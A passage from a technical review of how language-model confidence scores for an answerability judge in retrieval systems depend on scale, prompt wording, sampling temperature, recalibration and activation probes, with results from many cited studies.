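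There are several reasons to doubt the size of this gain. ECE also improved, but this seems to depend mostly on how the scores are grouped:

| ECE on knowledge questions | 0 to 100 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, groups of equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2, groups of equal size | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, groups of equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, groups of equal size | 0.078 | 0.075 |

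The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale nearly disappears when each group has the same number of answers. The efficiency measure splits scores into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95, very close to the scores models give most often, so a small shift in those scores could change the result. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. So many of Gemini's answers are tied at 100, and so many of those are wrong, that its AUROC couldn't be much above 0.6, but the paper gives 0.79. The 0 to 20 scale is easy to try, but it may not help.

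Unusual scoring ranges work worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept their scores close to the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the range. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference on either the 0 to 20 or the 0 to 100 scale.

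### Where token confidence is read

Token confidence also depends on the prompt, because the probability of a word depends on all the text before it. A program can therefore take an answer the model has already given, place it after a different prompt, and calculate a different confidence for the same words.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used this method to separate the effect of the prompt from any change in the answer. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, without supplied text, and stated the probability that each answer was right. Kim and Kang kept those answers and stated probabilities fixed and measured the token confidence of each answer after several prompts. The table shows how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

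| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence after the question alone | 0.57 |
| Token confidence after an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.72 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt, which also asked for a probability | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |

Stated confidence appears better than token confidence when token confidence is read after the bare question, but worse when it is read with the original prompt. This reversal was too large to attribute to statistical noise in 8 of the 20 combinations, and ECE also showed a clear reversal in 8. Studies that compare the two scores can therefore disagree just because they read token confidence with different prompts.

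Changing the prompt affected the level of confidence even more than the ranking. Average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, so a threshold chosen with one prompt would not work with the other. Kim and Kang also found that a correction fitted in one context didn't work in another.

This problem probably affects a yes/no judge less. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, AUROC changed by only 0.04 on average, and which score was better never changed. ECE still changed a lot for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The safest choice is to read the probability of "yes" in the same prompt that produced the verdict. The problem is most likely to arise when one model gives the verdict and a second model, with a shorter prompt, calculates its probability.

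### Paraphrases and unreadable replies

Prompts that mean the same thing seem to produce similar scores, at least in strong models. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) compared two prompts on 100 factual questions. One said "rate your confidence in the answer between 0 and 1", and the other asked for a confidence score alongside the answer. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

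The scores agree well, but the two wordings are nearly identical, and a correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Some of this unexplained variation may come from differences between runs. Correlation also doesn't measure a uniform shift. If one wording lowered every score by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but every text that had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 would fall below a threshold of 0.8.

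In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with ten wordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When a model's answer meant the same thing across wordings, the standard deviation of its stated confidence was only 0.01 to 0.02 on the two datasets in the paper's main results.

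However, stated confidence also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. Scores differed by only 0.03 to 0.07 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stability across paraphrases is not enough to make a score useful, because a score that never changed would also be stable.

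Their simulation shows that a confidence score can do well on standard measures while ignoring the answer. Each simulated question has a difficulty that sets the chance that any given answer is right. A score that reports only this chance gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. An answerability judge could do something similar by scoring how easy the question looks, or how relevant the passages are, without checking whether they contain the answer. A score that stays stable under rewording is therefore reassuring only if it falls when someone deletes the sentence that contains the answer.

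The wording of the text being judged can matter as much as the wording of the instructions. Kim and Kang gave their models correct answers to trivia questions in two accepted forms, and the models' stated confidence was 0.11 higher for the form closer to how they usually write. Across all four datasets, stated confidence was only 0.06 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. When a system drafts an answer and then asks a model to check it, the draft's wording could likewise affect the model's confidence.

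A paraphrase can also stop a program from reading the score. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small open models to grade answers against a reference answer and output only a number between 0 and 1. Across three wordings with the same meaning, the share of replies with no readable number was 1.8%, 4.4% and 10.7%. With the worst wording, 59% of one model's replies had no readable number. Four other models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always gave a readable number with the main wording, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5.

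Kale's correlations, which suggest that scores are stable, come from strong models, while unreadable replies are mainly a problem with small ones, so the two findings are compatible. Afrin and Shihab gave each unreadable reply a score of 0.5, and their conclusions about recalibration hardly changed when they left those replies out. In a live system with a threshold of 0.8, though, that default would make every unreadable reply trigger another search.

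Some reading errors are harder to spot because the program still finds a number. Afrin and Shihab's program takes the first number in the reply and moves anything outside the range to the nearest end. If an answerability judge wrote "The 1937 date is there, but Sydney's is missing", this program would read 1937 and record the maximum score of 1. Forcing the model to output only digits almost eliminated failures in two of the small models but caused 92 and 112 failures, out of 320 replies each, in two others. Asking for a whole number can also help. When Dai and Wang left out that instruction in a pilot, about 8% of the replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

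### Instructions to be careful

Version C tells the judge to look out for missing facts. If false "yes" verdicts fall, the judge may have become better at noticing missing facts, or it may just be answering "no" more often for every kind of text.

A standard model from signal detection theory separates these explanations. Suppose each text has an internal evidence score, and the judge outputs yes when this score is above a bar, t. The scores of texts without an answer follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of texts with an answer follow one centred on d, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

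```
"Yes" on texts with an answer      = 1 − Φ(t − d)
"Yes" on texts without an answer   = 1 − Φ(t)
AUROC                              = Φ(d / √2)
```

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The bar doesn't appear in the formula for AUROC, so moving it can't improve the ranking.

| | d | t | "Yes" with answer | "Yes" without answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |
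| Higher bar | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Better discrimination | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |

The higher bar halves the false yes rate, but the judge now rejects half of the texts that contain an answer. This can still be worthwhile if a false yes is worse than a needless search. Suppose half the texts contain an answer, and we give a false yes a weight of 4 and a needless search a weight of 1. The weighted error total per 100 texts then falls from about 77 to 57 with the higher bar, and to 40 with better discrimination. But if the judge gives a usable score, the owner can raise the threshold directly, without guessing how far a phrase like "be careful" will move the bar.

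*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how badly a careful instruction can work. The models answered questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on a false assumption, using only their own knowledge and no supplied text. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other also told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The table shows how often each model challenged the question, with 120 questions of each kind.

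| Use of the added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, false assumption | Llama 3.1 8B, sound question | Qwen2.5 7B, false assumption | Qwen2.5 7B, sound question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% that a hidden-state probe found most suspicious | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the instruction, Llama challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions, up from none. But it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic, so the 74% alone overstates how well the instruction worked. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than those with false assumptions.

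Under the bell-curve model, Llama's two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. Wagner also asked Llama directly whether each question's assumptions were sound, and its replies had an AUROC of 0.65. The instruction therefore seems to have changed how readily Llama challenged questions without helping it tell which ones were flawed. Qwen's challenges correspond to an AUROC just below 0.5, although its direct replies reached 0.64.

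About a quarter of the questions in the full dataset have a false assumption. In 1,000 such questions, Llama would challenge 185 of the 250 flawed ones and about 428 of the 750 sound ones, so 70% of its challenges would be mistaken. Using the probe to decide when to add the instruction would reduce that share to 50%. The probe helps because it adds information that the prompt alone didn't draw out of the model.

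An answerability judge has an easier task because it can look for the missing fact in the passages, so version C may well do better than Wagner's prompt. Version C still needs testing both on texts that contain the answer and on texts that lack it, as do general safety instructions such as telling the judge to output "no" whenever it has any doubt.

### Reasoning before the score

A prompt can also instruct the judge to list the facts the answer needs, look for each one, and only then give its verdict and score. Joren and colleagues use a prompt roughly like this. An explanation written after the score can't affect it. Reasoning before scoring can help the judge combine facts from several passages, but the score then follows text that supports one verdict.

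Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning can make a model overstate certainty. They took 300 statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports, in which scientists label their confidence from low to very high. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each statement without its label, asked it to predict the label, and varied how many tokens it could use for reasoning.

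The model's average predicted confidence was 6% above the scientists' with no reasoning and 21% above with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. Its excess over an international cancer agency's ratings of how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer also rose, from 16% without reasoning to 36% with up to 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, and the peak and trough are the highest and lowest results from many settings, so the exact shape of the curve isn't reliable. The evidence for overconfidence is more convincing because it appeared on both datasets.

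In this study, a model is well calibrated when it matches the experts' confidence in a statement, which differs from matching how often texts contain an answer. The researchers also varied the reasoning budget for only one model. In ConfidenceBench, where the score concerned the model's own correctness, more reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to a point. Some reasoning probably helps when the answer depends on several passages, but there's little reason to assume more will keep improving the score.

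An owner could let the judge reason before giving its verdict, then ask for the probability in a fresh prompt with the passages and the verdict but not the reasoning. This would stop the judge's argument from pushing the number up. But the new scores would need their own threshold and correction, because they would be measured under different conditions.

### Comparing two wordings

To compare two prompts, an owner should run both on the same labelled texts, including near misses, and count unreadable replies separately. The yes rates on texts with and without an answer show whether the threshold for a yes has moved, and AUROC shows whether the scores rank the texts better. Comparing ECE only makes sense after recalibrating both sets of scores, because otherwise a prompt can get a better ECE just by producing lower scores.

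A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well a prompt works. With 100 texts that contain the answer and 100 that don't, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86. Testing both prompts on the same texts makes the comparison more precise, but someone who tries ten wordings and keeps the best will still tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. The chosen wording needs a second test on new texts, with the correction and threshold refitted for it.

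## How temperature changes the score

Sampling temperature affects some confidence scores much more than others. Changing it can move a vote share from 0.73 to 0.98 while the judge's stated confidence hardly changes. None of the temperature studies below asked a judge whether a passage contains an answer, so we have to infer the effect from models that forecast events, answer trivia questions, compare two responses or grade a text.

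### One formula, two uses

The softmax function turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, after dividing each score by the temperature T:

```
probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

With only "yes" and "no", where "yes" leads by d:
probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))
```

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i. A temperature below 1 widens the highest-scoring token's lead over the others, and a temperature above 1 narrows it. The table shows the effect of temperature when the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first.

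| Sampling temperature | Probability of "yes", lead of 2 | Chance that at least 9 of 10 runs give "yes" | Probability of "yes", lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 66% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 20% | 0.52 |

The expected vote share equals the probability of "yes", so at a temperature of 1, a lead of 2 gives an average of about 8.8 yes votes in ten runs. Suppose the system answers only when the vote share is above 0.8, which requires at least nine of the ten votes, and otherwise searches again. For the same question and passage, it would almost always answer at a temperature of 0.5, answer about two times in three at 1, and usually search again at 2.

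At a temperature of 0, the program skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. All ten votes are then identical even when the top token leads by only 0.2, so the vote share no longer distinguishes close cases from obvious ones.

Temperature scaling also divides the judge's raw scores by a constant, but does so to make the reported probabilities fit labelled data. The owner records the raw scores for a set of labelled pairs, finds the constant that makes the resulting probabilities fit the labels, and divides later scores by it. This changes the reported probability but not the text the judge writes. The sampling and scaling temperatures can differ, so an owner could sample at 0.7 and divide by 1.9 when scaling.

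A judge that answers immediately produces the same raw token scores at every sampling temperature. Temperature only changes the number those scores are divided by before they are converted to probabilities. Software can report probabilities computed with or without that division, so it helps to check which kind a service returns before comparing token confidence across temperatures.

### When the judge reasons first

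The formula no longer predicts the vote share when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because temperature then affects every word leading up to it. For example, a hypothetical judge reading the opening bridge passage can begin its reasoning in three ways. At a temperature of 1, it has a 40% chance of first noting that the passage names both bridges, which leads it to output yes. It has a 30% chance of first looking for the Sydney date and a 30% chance of first listing the dates in the passage, and both lead it to output no.

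| Sampling temperature | Share of runs that end in "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.37 |

At a temperature of 1, most runs end in the correct answer, no. At 0, the judge always generates the most likely opening, so every run ends in the wrong answer, yes.

Token confidence can be close to 1 at the end of any of these runs, so it doesn't show any of this. Real reasoning has hundreds of points where runs can diverge, so the only practical way to find the vote share is to repeat the whole run.

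*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares answers with and without reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When the model answered without reasoning, the probabilities it computed matched the distribution of its sampled answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.982. When it reasoned first, the probability of its leading answer rose on 67% of questions. This increase often had little to do with whether the answer was right. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and made the model settle on the same wrong answer in 72%.

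### Stated confidence

The same paper tests stated confidence over the widest range of temperatures. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model 296 questions, ten times each, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, or 29,600 runs in all. Most prompts included retrieved news articles, but the model's task was to predict an outcome and state the probability that its prediction was right, rather than judge whether the articles contained an answer.

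Average stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. The model was therefore overconfident throughout, with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.15. Above 1.6, it began producing malformed replies. At 2.0, the program could extract an answer from only 92% of replies, and accuracy fell to 33%.

As the temperature rose, the model's answers to the same question disagreed more often, but its average stated confidence barely changed. That confidence therefore didn't reflect how easily the model could have given a different answer. Because average confidence is so stable, a small change in temperature shouldn't ruin a threshold. For the same reason, lowering the temperature won't fix overconfidence.

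Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested three open models at the temperature each developer recommends, at half of it and at a quarter of it. The models answered questions without a supplied text. Before answering a question, each model stated how likely it was to answer correctly. The researchers then sampled 100 answers and calculated the share that were right, which is nearly the quantity that P(IK) estimates. The table gives the Brier score of the stated probability, measured against that share.

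| Model and recommended temperature | TriviaQA: recommended | Half | Quarter | MMLU: recommended | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.6 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, 0.7 | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.261 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the scores are stable across temperatures, which seems fair for most of the table. A clear exception is gpt-oss-20b, whose score on TriviaQA got about 55% worse.

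Some of that rise may come from changes in the success rates used to score the confidence. The model's average accuracy on TriviaQA hardly changed, but its success rate on individual questions differed by about 14 percentage points (root mean square) between the highest and lowest temperatures. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 may give the same answer nearly every time at 0.25. Its success rate then moves towards 0 or 1, and a stated probability of 0.6 becomes a poor estimate. When Yang and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence on labelled questions, its Brier score rose only from 0.081 to 0.098.

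Sampling temperature doesn't change whether a passage gives Sydney's opening date, so the correct answerability judgment stays the same at any temperature. An answerability judge may therefore not show the same deterioration.

 

Averaging can also hide an increase in noise between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a judge rated how sycophantic a supplied response was at three sampling temperatures. The correlation between its average ratings and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88, while the variance of repeated ratings of the same response grew about tenfold. If runs are independent, averaging ten of them divides the variance by ten, so it would take about ten runs at the noisiest setting to match the variance of one run at the least noisy.

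### Vote share

Vote share depends on temperature far more directly, because without some randomness all ten runs give the same verdict. Every verdict then gets a confidence of 1, and the ECE equals the judge's error rate. A judge that is right 64% of the time, as Llama 70B was on JudgeBench, would have an ECE of about 0.36.

Radharapu and colleagues measured how temperature affects calibration in judges that compare two responses, using temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Calibration was worst at 0 and best at about 0.7 for most models, and higher temperatures helped little or not at all. They also varied the number of runs from 5 to 30. Ten runs worked best for most models, and with more runs the judges tended to become overconfident.

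A moderate temperature makes sense for a yes/no judge too. When the temperature is very low, nearly all vote shares are 0 or 1, so close calls get the same scores as obvious ones. When it is very high, the shares move towards 0.5, and with only ten runs, random variation hides the differences between texts. A temperature of 0.7 is a starting point and may not be the best setting in every case.

In the forecasting sweep, the average share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Accuracy was about 37% at 0.2 and 33% at 2.0. If the most common answer is right about as often as a single run, its share of runs was roughly 29 points above its accuracy at 0.2 and 3 points below it at 2.0.

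The sweep doesn't establish that 2.0 is the best setting, because the results don't include how well vote share separated right forecasts from wrong ones at each temperature. A score can match the average without separating them, as the constant score of 0.57 did in the first example. A judge's agreement also can't fall as far as the forecaster's did. Forecasts can scatter over many possible answers, but a judge chooses only between yes and no, so the more common verdict always has at least half the votes.

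### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Many people who use a language model as a judge set the temperature to 0 to get the same verdict every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much this improves consistency in two older OpenAI models that compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict.

| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
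|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, which process requests in batches, and to tiny rounding differences that can decide a near-tie. The experiment can't establish that this is the whole cause, because it also randomized which response came first. A judge that favours the first response would change its verdict with the order, even if its computing were repeatable.

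The flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. At a temperature of 1, about 28% of tasks had a flip rate above 20%, while a similar share had no flips. On average, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and eleven runs 95%. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs. Anyone using such a judge could therefore save money by running it a few times on every question and adding runs only where the first few disagree.

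Those figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show how far such agreement can diverge from correctness. They tested 21 judges at a temperature of 0, again on comparisons of two responses, with built-in reasoning turned off in the models that have it. For 16 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times.

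Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts on every repeat. It also had the strongest position bias: the share of verdicts it gave to the first response was 19 percentage points from an even split, even though each pair appeared in both orders. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct response, its agreement with them was the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

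A repeatable judge isn't always biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977, a position bias of 3.8 points, and some of the best agreement with human labels. But the owner can't tell from the number of identical verdicts whether a judge is accurate or biased. An answerability judge that mistakes relevance for sufficiency could give the same false yes for the opening bridge passage every time. To find that error, the owner has to check verdicts against labels or change the input and see how the judge responds. For example, deleting the answer sentence should change the verdict, while reordering the passages shouldn't.

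Essay grading gives a similar result for numerical scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays, and most also graded 1,400 English ones. Each model graded each essay it was given at least three times at temperature 0.7, with a smaller comparison at 0. The models worked from a supplied text, but they assessed its quality rather than whether it contained an answer.

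Most of the variation between repeated scores came from the sampling temperature, and one or two runs were enough to make a judge's scores reasonably dependable. But different judges gave the Portuguese essays average scores up to 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. This difference would not have been visible from correlations with the human grades, which were similar for all 12 judges, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correcting a harsh judge requires labels, because more runs only make its scores more consistent.

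### Recalibrating on labelled pairs

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction to fit because it has only one number, T, to choose. It is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and the added constant b set to 0.

The judge in the first section gave 60 pairs a score of 0.9 and 40 pairs a score of 0.2. The text contained the answer in 75% of the first group and 30% of the second. Setting T to about 1.9 maximizes the likelihood of these outcomes. It changes 0.9 to 0.76 and 0.2 to 0.33, and reduces ECE from 0.13 to about 0.02 on the pairs used for fitting.

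This works well because that judge's scores were too extreme in both directions. Temperature scaling moves all scores towards 0.5 or all scores away from it, and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It therefore can't correct a bias towards yes. If only 30% of the texts scored 0.7 contain an answer, their score should be 0.3, but no value of T will bring it below 0.5.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the labelled pairs by score and finds the corrected values that fit the outcomes best, provided that a higher score never gets a lower corrected value. Where neighbouring groups are out of order, it merges them. Here is an invented example with 20 pairs at each score:

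| Judge's score | Texts that contain an answer | Frequency | Isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| 0.70 | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| 0.90 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The correction moves 0.70 down to 0.325, which temperature scaling cannot do, but it needs more data. The top value comes from 20 pairs, and the 95% interval for 15 out of 20 is about 53% to 89%, so the owner still wouldn't know whether scores of 0.99 belong above a threshold of 0.8. Merging groups also creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

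Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to two confidence scores from three models on seven datasets. One was the model's stated confidence, and the other was the token probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it could answer the question. The Brier score improved in 41 of the 42 cases, and some of the gains were very large. For Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on SimpleQA, the Brier score fell from 0.467 to 0.027.

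Nearly all of that last gain could have come from learning that Qwen3-8B is almost always wrong on SimpleQA, without any improvement in telling which questions it gets right. The model answered only 3.1% of the questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.031 would have produced a Brier score of at most 0.030.

### When a correction carries over

Yang and colleagues fitted each correction on questions from the dataset it was tested on or a closely related one. A live system often has to apply a correction to questions unlike those it was fitted on, and the evidence that corrections still work in that case is mixed. Zhuang and colleagues' Platt correction for search passages helped on a newer collection but was unreliable in other domains.

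*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports both outcomes in mathematics, using 580 attempts at competition problems that differed from the training questions. For an ordinary Qwen3-8B, token confidence still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.270 after isotonic regression. For a version trained to state better-calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the 0.143 of a hidden-state probe. So the correction method may matter less than whether the original score means the same thing on the new questions.

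The greatest risk to a fitted correction is a large change in how often the outcome is positive. Yang and colleagues' hidden-state probes, which also learn from labelled examples, had this problem. The gpt-oss-20b probe trained on GSM8K, where the model is right 96% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.029 on new GSM8K questions and 0.863 on SimpleQA, where the model is right 4% of the time. A correction fitted on a collection where 80% of texts contain an answer risks the same kind of error when used on one where 20% do.

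Temperature scaling can recover useful differences between saturated token probabilities if the program stored enough digits. With T = 5, for example, scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 become 0.80 and 0.91. If the program rounded both to 1, the difference is lost. Dividing by T also can't change a score of exactly 1, because its raw lead is infinite. Jev often gave such scores, and a program has to move them away from the ends of the scale before it can correct them.

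Even with every digit, the correction can't help if right and wrong verdicts have the same scores. When Radharapu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities of seven judges on JudgeBench, AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones changed by less than 0.015 for every judge. It was close to 0.5 for most of them both before and after. (It changed at all only because these judges write many tokens, and scaling each one before combining them can slightly alter the order.)

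The main error in Sunkavalli's essay judges was a constant shift in their scores. Human grades on 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that recalibration could remove. In the worst case, recalibration reduced the share of students whom a judge wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

These corrections also go out of date when the model changes. In all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between model versions, the newer version was harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts. Anyone running an answerability judge could likewise keep a fixed set of labelled question-passage pairs and rescore it whenever the model, the prompt or the sampling temperature changes. With a lead of 2 and no reasoning, for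 example, the expected vote share is 0.95 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.88 at 1, so a correction fitted at one temperature would be wrong at the other.

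## Why confidence in an answer does not show that the text lacks one

A system could skip the judge, let the model answer, and treat low confidence in that answer as a sign that the text lacks an answer. This saves a model call, and the model computes token probabilities anyway.

A model's confidence can show whether the text contains an answer only if a missing answer lowers that confidence and other problems mostly don't. A model given the opening bridge passage can still answer "Sydney" with near certainty if it remembers the Sydney date. A weaker model may hesitate even when it has both dates, because it has to combine two passages.

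The table shows an invented example with 1,000 questions, where 600 of the texts contain the answer.

| | Questions | High-confidence answers | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains the answer, model is right | 450 | 360 | 90 |
| Text contains the answer, model is wrong | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| Text lacks the answer | 400 | 140 | 260 |

When the text contains the answer, confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75. They are worse at distinguishing texts that contain an answer from texts that don't, with an AUROC of only 0.66. A system that searched again after every low-confidence answer would run 195 needless searches and still answer 140 questions from texts that lack the answer.

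Confidence is low about as often when the model misreads a text that contains the answer (70% of cases) as when the text lacks the answer (65%). These problems need different remedies, because another search can find a missing fact but won't help a model that misreads good passages.

### Answer confidence with supplied text

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test, because their questions came with passages. On the invented news stories, four methods that score a generated answer ranked the sufficient text above the insufficient one in only 50.3% to 52.0% of comparisons, where guessing gets 50%. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.676 on the same dataset when asked whether the text was sufficient. Luna is probably much stronger than the local models used for the four methods, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

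Because the events were invented, the most likely cause is that a near-miss passage gives the model a plausible answer, as with Park and Lee's Nobel Prize question. An answer copied from a passage can have a high token probability even if it answers a different question.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to whether a model should search. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence predicted correct answers to biomedical questions. AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.83 on two easier benchmarks but only 0.45 to 0.47 on the hardest, MedXpertQA. Sampling five answers didn't help there, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Searching for every question beat the best confidence-based rule by 9.6 percentage points.

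### Unanswerability in the activations

A model can answer confidently even when it has detected a problem. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models of that period on questions with supplied passages. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other added a hint that the question might be unanswerable and told the model what to reply in that case. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples per dataset.

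The table gives the F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a method catches with the share of its "unanswerable" verdicts that are right. The last row gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the size of each test set.

| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
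| Plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Prompt with hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| "Unanswerable" every time | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, Flan-T5 answered nearly every question, but the probe still identified many of the unanswerable ones. Adding the hint greatly changed the model's replies but hardly changed the probe's score. The information was therefore in the activations even without the hint. The Natural Questions figures are less impressive than they look, because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable.

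The activations also influenced what the models wrote. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the part of Flan-UL2's activations that the probe relied on, the model's F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Without the erasure, accepting an "unanswerable" reply anywhere among the model's top three candidates, rather than only in first place, raised the score from 50.1 to 65.4.

### One direction for "the passage lacks an answer"

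Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal that would carry over between datasets. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 4,000 question-passage pairs from each of SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, half of them unanswerable. They used a plain prompt, which asked for an answer, and an abstention prompt, which instructed the model to check first whether the passage could answer the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it couldn't.

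To find the direction, they ran both kinds of question through the model with the abstention prompt and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

```
v     = mean activation (unanswerable) − mean activation (answerable)
score = (activation · v) / |v|
```

This gave many candidate directions. The researchers added each one to the model's activations on separate validation examples and kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The best layers were near the middle of both models. They classified a new question as unanswerable if its score was above a fitted threshold.

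The direction had an average F1 score of 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma on the dataset it came from, with answerable and unanswerable questions weighted equally. A logistic-regression probe scored slightly higher, at 86.5% and 87.8%. Both methods identified more unanswerable questions than either prompt did. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions identified fell by an average of 30.2% for the probe and 7.4% for the direction.

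That average hides large shifts in the other kind of error. The table shows some of Llama's results before and after Lavi and colleagues fitted a new threshold on labelled examples from the new dataset.

| Direction learned on | Tested on | Answerable accepted, old threshold | Unanswerable caught, old threshold | Answerable accepted, new threshold | Unanswerable caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
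| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 93% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 16% | 98% | 77% | 77% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 100% | 19% | 87% | 78% |
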